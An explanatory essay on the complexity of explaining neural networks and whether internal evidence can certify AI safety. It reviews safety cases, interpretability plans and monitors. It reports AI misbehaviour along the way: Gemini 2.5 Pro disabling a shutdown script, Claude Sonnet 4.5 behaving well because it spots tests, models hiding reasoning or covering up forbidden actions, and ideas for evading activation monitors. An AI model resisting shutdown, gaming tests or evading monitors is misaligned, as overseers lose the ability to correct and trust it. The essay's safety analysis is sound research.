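# What the hardness of explaining neural networks implies for certifying AI models through their internals

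## Explanations, circuits and what it means for a problem to be hard

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which adds up weighted signals from the previous layer and passes on a number. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the millions or billions of weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Interpretability research tries to recover that rule, or at least the part behind a given behaviour, and some AI developers want to use its findings as evidence that a model is safe.

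Exact explanations can require a great deal of computation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a kind of model is less interpretable the harder it is to compute answers to precise questions about its decisions. Neural networks rank poorly on this measure. Researchers have since proved that many exact questions about networks, including questions about their inner workings, have no efficient general method unless some widely believed conjectures are false. Whether these results undermine a safety argument depends on what counts as an explanation and on what remains possible without an efficient general method.

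### Reasons for a single decision

Suppose a model f takes n yes-or-no features as input and outputs 0 or 1. Real networks take pixels or words, but hardness proved for these simple models carries over to richer ones, because any method that could explain the richer models could also explain the simple ones.

Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant (output 1) who owns property, and also one who has both a steady income and a guarantor. With x1 for property, x2 for income and x3 for the guarantor,

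f(x1, x2, x3) = x1 OR (x2 AND x3).

One applicant has all three, so the input is x = (1,1,1) and f(x) = 1. Why did the model approve? One kind of answer names features that settle the matter on their own. A set S of features is a **sufficient reason** for x if

f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S.

Here {x1} is a sufficient reason, because anyone who owns property gets approval, whatever their income. The set {x2, x3} is another. {x2} alone is not, because an applicant with an income but no property or guarantor, (0,1,0), gets a refusal.

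The full set {x1, x2, x3} is also a sufficient reason, but the full set always is, so the applicant learns nothing from it. Short reasons are more informative, and "short" can mean two things. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if removing any feature makes it insufficient, and *minimum* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. The reason {x2, x3} is minimal, since neither income nor guarantor suffices alone, but it is not minimum, because {x1} is also sufficient and has only one feature.

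A procedure can find a minimal reason in n checks by starting with all n features and trying to drop each in turn, leaving a feature out only if the remaining set is still sufficient. The result depends on the order. If the procedure tries x1 first, it drops x1 and ends at {x2, x3}, which it can't shrink further, but if it tries x2 and x3 first, it ends at {x1}. No general rule gives the right order in advance, so guaranteeing a minimum reason, unlike a minimal one, requires some kind of search over sets.

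The applicant might instead want to know what would have changed the decision. A set A of features is a **contrastive reason** for x if some input y differs from x only on features in A and f(y) ≠ f(x). The set {x1, x2} is contrastive because removing property and income gives (0,0,1), which the model refuses. The set {x1, x3} is also contrastive. No single feature is a contrastive reason, because the model still approves the applicant if only one feature is removed.

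A set of features is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not a sufficient reason. For example, {x1, x2} is contrastive because the only feature outside it is x3, and a guarantor alone does not secure approval. A set can also be both contrastive and a sufficient reason. Changing {x1, x2} can bring a refusal, and holding it fixed guarantees approval because it contains x1.

Terminology varies between papers. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) uses "abductive explanation" for a sufficient reason, "subset-minimal" for minimal and "cardinality-minimal" for minimum. It also distinguishes local explanations, which cover one input or a listed few, from global explanations, which cover every possible input. For example, "This applicant got approval because of her property" is a local explanation, and "The model approves every property owner"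 is a global one.

### Checking a reason by brute force

Checking a sufficient reason takes a lot of computation because its definition contains the words "for every input y". The features in S keep their current values while the others vary. Each way of filling in the others is a *completion*, and with n features there are 2^(n−|S|) completions, where |S| is the number of features in S. The simplest way to check S is to run the model on all of them.

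Checking {x1} this way takes four runs: (1,0,0), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), all with output 1. Checking {x2, x3} takes two. But with 100 features and a candidate set of 10, there are 2^90 completions, about 1.2 × 10^27. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 39 billion years. That is the time for checking one candidate, and any of 2^100 sets might be the smallest sufficient one.

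Brute force is only the most naive method. For a decision tree, which tests one feature after another until it reaches a verdict, a quick inspection of the branches replaces the whole enumeration. The theory of hardness is about whether neural networks have a comparable shortcut.

### Circuits

Sufficient and contrastive reasons identify parts of the input, while much of the research on network internals tries to identify parts of the network itself. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a network as a graph of components, which may be neurons, attention heads or filters, depending on the level of detail the user wants. A **circuit** is a subgraph thought to produce some behaviour of interest. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) takes single neurons as the components, so a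 circuit there is a subset of the neurons.

The lender's rule fits into a network with two inner neurons:

a = max(0, x1)

b = max(0, x2 + x3 − 1)

output 1 if a + b − 1 ≥ 0, otherwise 0.

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, is common in real networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Approval based on property goes through neuron a, and neuron b fires only if the applicant has both income and a guarantor.

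The standard way to test whether {a} is a circuit for approving our applicant is *patching*, which means fixing the components outside the circuit, here b, at constant values. With b fixed at zero and input (1,1,1), neuron a gives 1, the sum is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the output is still 1. A circuit is **faithful** if it gives the model's output on the inputs it is meant to cover, so {a} is faithful at (1,1,1). By the same arithmetic {b} is faithful there too, so two circuits with no neuron in common both account for the same decision.

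Neither circuit is globally faithful. The model approves an applicant with income and a guarantor but no property, (0,1,1), while {a} refuses. It also approves an applicant with only property, while {b} refuses. No circuit smaller than the whole network matches the model on all eight inputs. Adolfi and colleagues connect failures like these with "interpretability illusions", simplified accounts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on the inputs someone examined but fail on others.

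The verdict also depends on the patch. If b is fixed at 1, its value for our applicant, the circuit {a} approves everyone, including somebody with none of the three features. Hadad and colleagues repeat the usual objection that zero is an arbitrary patch value and may never have occurred in training. Common alternatives are the average activation or activations sampled from other inputs. A claim that a circuit is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs, the patch and how much disagreement is allowed. Some researchers accept a small average error on a sample. Hadad and colleagues also consider a far stricter requirement, that the circuit's output stay within a tolerance δ of the model's output at every point of a continuous region of inputs. Such a region contains infinitely many inputs, so checking them one by one is impossible even in principle. They instead use a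 verifier, a program that proves or refutes a stated property of a network over a whole region of inputs.

Adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, whereas a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, and six components, v1 to v6. The components compute x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2 and 0 respectively, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x2.

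- {v1} is a minimum circuit: it computes x2 by itself.
- {v2, v4} is faithful, because x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, and neither half works alone. It is minimal without being minimum. Add v1 to it and the output is always 0.
- {v1, v2, v3} resists the removal of any one component. Remove v2 and v3 together, though, and what remains is still faithful.

So one-by-one pruning, which reliably finds a minimal sufficient reason, can stop too early on a circuit. Hadad and colleagues call {v1, v2, v3} "locally minimal" and reserve "subset-minimal" for circuits like {v2, v4}, from which no component or group of components can be removed. Here, "minimal" without a qualifier means subset-minimal. Adolfi and colleagues also define a much weaker notion, *quasi-minimality*, which requires only that a circuit contain at least one component whose removal breaks it, however many unnecessary components it also contains.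 The circuit {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} is quasi-minimal. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, found a similar problem with one influential set of formal criteria. A circuit can pass the tests for being faithful, complete (leaving out nothing the model uses) and minimal while a smaller one also passes all three.

### P, NP and the levels above

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the running time they require grows with the size of the input. For questions about a network, the input includes the network and all its weights. The class **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of the input size in steps. Running a network on one input is in P. "Efficient" is the usual shorthand for polynomial time. For an input of size n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that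 takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

Many problems seem to lie outside P but have answers that are easy to check. A problem is in **NP** if every yes answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time program can check. "Can a change to at most k features flip the output?" is in NP because the altered input is a short proof, which can be checked by running the model on it. A no answer to this question has no obvious short proof. A problem is in **coNP** if every no answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. "Is S a sufficient reason?" is in coNP because one completion with a different output proves that S is not sufficient.

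The question "Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?" combines the two. Someone who answers yes can write down the set S, but checking that S is sufficient is itself a coNP problem. Problems of this form (there exists a set such that for all completions the output stays the same) make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, at the **second level** of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP form the first level.

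Counting problems involve finding how many completions have output 1, not just whether one exists. This is equivalent to finding the probability of approval when each free feature is set by a fair coin flip. The class for these problems is #P ("sharp P"). An exact count also answers the sufficiency question, because S is sufficient if the number of completions that keep the original output equals 2^(n−|S|).

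| Question about the lender's model at (1,1,1) | What would settle it | Class of the general problem |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most two features flip the output? | A yes: the altered input (0,0,1) | NP |
| Is {x2} a sufficient reason? | A no: the completion (0,1,0) | coNP |
| Is there a sufficient reason with one feature? | A yes: {x1}, together with a check that it is sufficient | Second level |
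| How many completions of {x2} give output 1? | A full count: 3 of 4 | #P |

For ReLU networks, Barceló and colleagues proved that each of these problems is among the hardest in its class. The same pattern holds for circuits. Confirming that a small circuit is faithful on one given input only requires running it once and comparing its output with the full network's, so the search for such a circuit is in NP. If the circuit has to be faithful on every input, the condition again has "there exists" followed by "for all", which moves the problem up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

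### Reductions and approximation

Researchers show that a problem is hard by using a **reduction** rather than by examining every possible algorithm for it. A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another. If problem A translates into problem B, a fast method for B yields a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A.

The classic starting point is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula consists of clauses joined by AND, and each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. To turn this into a question about sufficient reasons, we build a network that computes the formula. Neuron b above already acts as an AND gate, max(0, 1 − x) acts as NOT, and the two together give OR. We then run the network on the all-zeros input. If the output is 1, the formula is satisfiable.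 If the output is 0, we ask whether the *empty* set is a sufficient reason for it, meaning that the output is 0 whatever the features are. The formula is unsatisfiable if the answer is yes and satisfiable if it is no.

A fast way to check sufficient reasons in arbitrary networks would therefore let us solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem in NP, because they all reduce to 3-SAT. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

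A sufficient reason close to the minimum size would often be enough, such as one at most twice that size or one at most five features larger. On the lender's model, {x2, x3} is at most twice the minimum size. A proof that a problem **cannot be approximated** within a stated margin shows that no polynomial-time method stays within that margin on every input, again assuming a conjecture such as P ≠ NP. Adolfi and colleagues examine fixed and proportional margins, as well as methods that may fail on a few problem instances or with a small probability.

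The approximation margin usually applies only to size, so an approximate answer must still be exactly sufficient or exactly faithful. A set of features that fixes the output for 99 percent of completions relaxes sufficiency instead, and a theorem that the minimum size is hard to approximate does not automatically cover it.

Another way to deal with a hard problem is to look for a quantity that stays small in practice. A problem is **fixed-parameter tractable** for a quantity k, such as the size of the explanation, if some algorithm solves it in time F(k) · n^c, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and F may grow extremely fast. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recalls that Vertex Cover, the problem of finding k points in a graph that between them touch every link, takes 2^k steps times a polynomial, so k = 10 multiplies the running time by about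 a thousand however big the graph is. A problem is **W[1]-hard** for k if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for Clique, the problem of finding k points that are all linked to one another. Researchers generally believe that Clique has no such algorithm. The obvious method for Clique tries every set of k points, which means about 10^23 sets for k = 10 in a graph of a thousand points.

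### What the results assume

Nobody has proved that P differs from NP. If they were equal, 3-SAT and every problem on the first two levels would have polynomial-time algorithms. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post by complexity theorist Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, gives two reasons for believing that they differ. Many people have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems and failed, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would make *all* of NP easy. Gasarch finds the second reason more compelling, though it isn't a proof.

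Recent events show that a condition of this kind matters. Gasarch's post discusses three other hardness assumptions that AI systems refuted in October 2026. The most prominent was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic independently produced algorithms whose exponent grows a little more slowly than n. Any lower bound whose proof assumed the hypothesis no longer has that proof, though the bound may still be true.

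Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not refute P ≠ NP. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm brings nothing new for other well-known NP problems such as Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Szeider computed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer's memory could hold. The refutation does remove one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1], the conjecture behind W[1]-hardness, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied it. But nobody has refuted FPT ≠ W[1], and Molter uses it to re-establish many of the lower bounds that had relied on the hypothesis.

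P ≠ NP is also a modest assumption, because it rules out polynomial time for NP-complete problems but doesn't settle how slow the best algorithm must be. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose filling that gap with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990. It allows the exponent in 3-SAT's running time to be slightly smaller than the input length L, as in the new algorithms, but not as small as L^0.99 or any other power of L below 1. If it holds, solving 3-SAT still takes very nearly exponential time.

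The other limit is that the theorems concern the **worst case**. A problem is hard in this sense if no efficient method solves every instance, even if most instances are easy. For example, a network with a million features whose output copies x1 has a one-feature explanation that a simple program could find. Hardness is also defined for inputs that grow without bound, so these theorems don't establish how long a particular network of fixed size would take.

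Adolfi and colleagues argue for worst-case analysis because researchers know too little about which instances occur in practice to justify other assumptions. That is reasonable for an initial analysis. They also argue that the worst-case results seem to reflect real difficulty, since existing methods often return unfaithful circuits in experiments. This evidence is weaker, because a crude search method can miss a faithful circuit even when one is easy to find.

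## How developers propose to use model internals as evidence of safety

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer has to convince someone, such as its own board or a regulator, that the release is acceptable. It can do this with a **safety case**, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where it will be used. The developer usually prepares the safety case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and the decision-makers receive it. Safety cases are common in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. A safety case covers one system, unlike the safety frameworks some AI companies already have, which are policies for managing risk across the whole organisation.

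For a frontier model, the main claim might be that using it to write code inside the company will not lead to a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument for such a claim. The first three are that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to stop it, and that it is trustworthy despite being capable of harm. The fourth, for when systems are much more powerful, is that developers can defer to AI advisers that have proved credible.

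The argument from inability is the simplest, but it stops working once models are capable enough. An argument from trustworthiness then has to address the possibility that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Internal evidence could help, because a model that conceals its intentions in its answers may still represent them in its activations, the numbers its neurons pass on. It can also support an argument from control, if a monitor reads the activations and raises an alarm. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between using interpretability only to detect misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) and using it to remove misalignment. If interpretability is used only for detection, the safety case also needs evidence that the detector is accurate, for instance from a red team that tries to defeat it.

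### Four uses of internal evidence

The least demanding use of model internals is to find a specific defect, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Once an auditor reports the defect, other people can check it without trusting the auditor's method, by writing inputs that make the model misbehave. The defect is real even if the method misses most others and rests on a poor theory of how the network works.

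To monitor a model for a known signal, the developer starts with a pattern of activations that tends to accompany a behaviour such as deception, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to detect that pattern while the model is running. The developer can do this without knowing how the network produces the pattern, but needs to know how often the probe misses real cases and how often it raises false alarms. Both rates have to hold for the inputs the model will receive in use.

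Finding and monitoring both support a **detection claim**, a claim that a method found, or would probably find, a given problem in a model.

Sometimes the bad behaviour is already known and the question is why it happened. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, imagines a model that puts a major security vulnerability into important monitoring code. The model may have been confused or may have been sabotaging its overseers, and the right response is very different in the two cases. Confirming the mechanism therefore requires ruling out rival explanations that also fit the facts. But the explanation only has to hold for this behaviour and close variants, so a circuit that is faithful on a short list of inputs might be enough.

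The most demanding use of model internals is to support an **absence claim**, a claim that a model has no dangerous property of a given kind. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recalls an old hope of reverse-engineering a model so completely that researchers could "say for sure there's no deception there". Such a claim has to cover untested contexts and mechanisms that nobody thought to look for. No single transcript can confirm it, although one bad transcript refutes it, just as one completion can refute a sufficient reason.

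An unsuccessful search gives some support to an absence claim. Suppose auditors think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and their scan would catch 90 percent of such goals and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls to 0.01/0.91, or about 1 percent. If the scan would catch only 30 percent, the chance falls only to about 7 percent. The argument therefore depends on the share of hidden goals the scan catches, which researchers can measure only on models whose problems they already know about, usually because they planted them. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

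### Anthropic's plans from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic has tied interpretability to safety assurance more explicitly than other developers. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* lists mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, among the research directions the company was most excited about. In 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels. The policy did not set requirements for level 4 (ASL-4), but suggested that they might call for methods that did not yet exist, such as using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. This is a claim that those behaviours are absent, though showing that they are unlikely is weaker than proving that they cannot occur.

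In November 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched what an ASL-4 safety case could look like. According to *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post about this work, one sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability, another on control, and a third on an analysis of the model's incentives. All three are for models that might be capable of sabotage, so a developer can't argue that the models are safe because they are incapable of it. *Safety cases*, a third-party summary, describes the interpretability sketch as using "sparse autoencoders or similar techniques" to identify concerning patterns of thought. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items features and hope that each stands for a single concept.

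The sketches include a test of the method itself, in which a red team tries to build a misaligned model that can misbehave in a specific context without the safety tests catching it. If the tests reliably catch such models, developers can estimate how often they would catch a misaligned model. A reader commenting on the post proposed asking Claude, Anthropic's model, for a travel guide to San Francisco that activates its internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge as little as possible, and seeing whether larger models get better at this. If they do, a monitor that reads activations becomes less reliable as models improve. Grosse presented the sketches as hypothetical and wrote that none of them fully succeeds in addressing the risk of sabotage.

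*The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known statement of the company's ambitions. Amodei argues that behaviour alone is poor evidence about deception, because relying on it is like trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The long-run aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again. Amodei expected formal tests of this kind to be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys ASL-4 models.

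Anthropic's goal in the essay was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", and Amodei would "bet strongly" on a reliable diagnostic for even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Both are detection claims. Amodei also hopes that looking inside models might let developers systematically block *all* jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. That would require an absence claim, that no working jailbreak remains, which a method that detects most problems would not establish.

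Amodei's evidence fits the weaker goal better. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If that is right, the researchers had mapped at most about 3 percent of the model's concepts. An auditor can find a serious defect in the mapped part, but showing that the model has no such defect requires accounting for the rest as well.

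In another experiment, a red team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model, and several blue teams tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging for finding problems, but the blue teams knew the model had a flaw, so the exercise did not test whether they could correctly conclude that a model had none.

### The first safety case for a deployed model

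*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assesses whether misaligned actions that Anthropic's deployed models might take on their own could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It puts the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible".

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, Bowman (2025) described the resulting document as the first from a frontier developer that could reasonably be called a safety case for this kind of risk. The document itself uses the weaker term "risk report". Bowman explained that in other industries a safety case implies rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics, and that AI safety has nothing comparable yet.

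The team had planned to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would notice and intervene if it tried. Interpretability was one possible source of evidence about intent. The team wanted independent arguments because, if each had a 10 percent chance of being wrong and the errors were unrelated, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a thousand.

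The plan didn't work when applied to real models. The argument from capability was dubious because, without monitoring, the models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The argument from control depended on monitoring infrastructure that no frontier developer had fully in place, and monitoring involved awkward trade-offs with privacy and response time.

The argument about intent came closest to working. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out rare failures in which something in the context makes a model depart from its normal persona. The altered persona might do damage within a single conversation. If this happened once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1 percent chance of including a case, while 100 million conversations in deployment would include about a hundred.

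A scan for persistent hidden goals would not close this gap, because the bad persona might appear only in contexts nobody had scanned. Bowman's explanation relies on rarity and missing statistics, not computational complexity. Still, an argument that covers every context must hold for every input, and that same requirement makes a sufficient reason computationally demanding to check.

The published report therefore took a more piecemeal approach. It listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety research, stealing its own weights or sabotaging government decisions. It then defended a few dozen small claims about the model's alignment and the company's monitoring, and used them to argue, in a couple of pages per pathway, that the risk was low. An internal team and METR, an independent non-profit, reviewed the report. Both disagreed with some details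 or framings but agreed with the conclusion.

The project took about six months, much of it spent asking people across the company who would notice a given behaviour and how quickly they would respond. A file-permissions issue that nobody had been tracking turned out to be crucial in two or three of the pathways. The exercise also showed how interpretability methods the company had not prioritised could make parts of the case much stronger. An argument built this way can use a modest finding from interpretability without relying on it to support the whole claim.

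### Why the laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, find a measurable stand-in for it in today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

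Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but the reason was that it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the activations on the second from those on the first:

v = a(test) − a(real).

During the alignment tests, they replaced the model's activations a with a − cv, where c sets the strength of the change. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. The method did not require understanding how Sonnet recognises a test. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better than this subtraction. The 8 percent could be misleading if v also contains concepts related to misbehaviour, because subtracting v could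 then itself make the model behave worse. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it happened here.

They give two broad reasons for the change. One is opportunity. Models now show behaviours such as scheming and awareness of tests that earlier models did not, and researchers can also train a model to have a known hidden goal and then practise finding it. The other is disappointment with the ambitious programme, for several technical reasons:

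- Networks appear to store more concepts than they have neurons, a phenomenon called superposition, which makes it hard to separate one concept from another.
- Sparse autoencoders reproduce activations with a substantial error. Larger ones find new concepts in what smaller ones left out, so the error is not just noise.
- When researchers disable a component, other components may compensate. This "self-repair" can make an important component look unimportant, a serious problem for the patching tests that identify circuits.
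- Models increasingly work over many turns and call external tools, so there is more to explain than a single pass through the network.
- Networks designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier models.

The post does not cite computational hardness theorems among its reasons. It mentions increased "algorithmic complexity", but the phrase refers to the models' use of sampling, long interactions and tools. Superposition and self-repair may well make exact explanations computationally demanding, but the team encountered them as obstacles in experiments, and it does not rule out the ambitious programme succeeding with more time and investment.

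Nanda and colleagues also no longer believe that evidence from internals is inherently more rigorous than evidence from behaviour. In one investigation, they studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they never needed to examine its internals. For a safety case, this means that a claim about internals, like any other evidence, deserves weight only if its predictions come true.

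Anthropic described a similar shift a year later. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December 2026 the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes model cognition at different levels of abstraction. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

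Lindsey attributes the change of course mainly to urgency. Developers have long relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but models increasingly reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Developers also want to predict how training will shape behaviour because, according to Lindsey, alignment training often generalises poorly. These reasons concern what safety work needs now, not computational complexity, so the change of course is at most indirect evidence about how much the hardness theorems matter in practice.

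Of the four uses, both teams have moved away from absence claims and towards finding problems, monitoring and explaining particular behaviours. But interest in deeper understanding continues. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability company. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire's Nick Cammarata, who disputes the view that individual neurons usually mix unrelated concepts.

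The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, still pursues a demanding form of this evidence. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the procedure it hopes to develop. Researchers would watch a model during training, detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour. Given a description of the inputs the model will meet, the estimator would estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. This could work even if no test had produced a catastrophic failure, the situation in which the argument about intent in Anthropic's report failed. Computing the exact probability would require solving a counting problem that is #P-hard for general ReLU networks. ARC wants only an estimate, and it hopes to exploit structure that training creates and that the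 networks in a worst-case proof need not have.

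## The case that hardness undermines certification through internals

Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their interpretability plans for practical reasons, but some researchers argue that some of the original goals were infeasible from the start. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) conclude that basic questions about circuits are "already infeasibly demanding to answer even approximately". They caution against treating interpretability as a shortcut to safe systems and suggest tackling problems before training instead, for example by choosing training data more carefully.

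Applied to certification, the argument has four premises:

1. To certify through its internals that a model is safe, a developer needs explanations that are faithful to the model, including on inputs nobody has tested.
2. People can use an explanation only if it is short.
3. No efficient method finds short, faithful explanations for every neural network.
4. No efficient method reliably finds explanations close to the shortest, either.

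If all four premises are true, a developer can't count on any efficient method to supply the explanations that certification needs. Theorems support only the two premises about finding explanations, given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The other two are about what certification requires and what people can read.

Adolfi and colleagues point out that because the theorems concern the task, they apply to every possible method, whether people or machines carry it out. Handing the search to an AI system would therefore not avoid the problem. Full access to the network doesn't avoid it either. Researchers can read every weight and switch off any neuron, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, but a network with n neurons has 2^n possible circuits, and being able to test any one of them does not help a researcher choose which to test.

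A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. For example, there are exponentially many ways to connect a set of towns by road, yet fast algorithms find the cheapest. Showing that explanations are hard to find therefore requires a proof.

### Networks compared with simpler models

Barceló and colleagues compared ReLU networks with two simpler kinds of model, perceptrons and free binary decision diagrams. A perceptron is a network with no hidden layers that adds up weighted features and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is a generalised decision tree in which branches can merge and no path tests the same feature twice.

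| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Complete for the second level |
| How many completions give output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The lender's rule shows why short reasons are easy to find in a perceptron. A perceptron can compute the rule by approving whenever 2·x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2. For the applicant with property, income and a guarantor, property contributes 2 to the total and the other features contribute 1 each. We can find a minimum sufficient reason by adding features in order of contribution, largest first, until approval is certain whatever values the remaining features take. Property alone guarantees a total of at least 2,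 so {x1} is a minimum sufficient reason, and we can find it without searching through sets of features.

In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, so there may be no fixed ranking to follow. The two-neuron network described earlier computes the same rule as this perceptron, so the difficulty of explaining a model depends on how it is represented as well as on what it does.

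The comparison supports the premise that short explanations of networks are hard to find, but it also gives a reason not to read too much into hardness. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, the textbook example of an interpretable model. People can follow a tree's decision from top to bottom without finding the smallest reason for it. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and they note that the ranking of models depends on the questions asked.

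### How a puzzle becomes a network

In a paper published a year after their first, Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding small sufficient reasons is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. The proof translates the Clique problem into a question about a network. An example of Clique is deciding whether a party includes k guests who all know one another.

Suppose the guests are Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev, and k = 3. Ann knows Ben, Ann knows Cara, Ben knows Cara, and Cara knows Dev. The network has:

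- one input feature for each guest, equal to 1 if the guest is present;
- one hidden neuron for each pair who know each other, max(0, u + v − 1), which gives 1 only if both u and v are present;
- an output of 1 if at least three hidden neurons give 1, because three people form three pairs.

When everyone is present, all four hidden neurons give 1, and so does the output. {Ann, Ben, Cara} is a sufficient reason with three features, because these guests activate three hidden neurons whether or not Dev is there. {Ben, Cara, Dev} is not a sufficient reason, because if Ann is absent, only two hidden neurons are active and the output falls to 0.

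The same reasoning works for any party. Three guests can guarantee the output only if they activate three hidden neurons when everybody else is absent. Since three guests form only three pairs, all three must know each other. A fast method for finding small sufficient reasons would therefore solve Clique quickly, and with it every problem in NP. The difficulty comes from having to choose guests who together guarantee the output, not from depth or unusual weights, since the network is shallow and all its weights equal 1.

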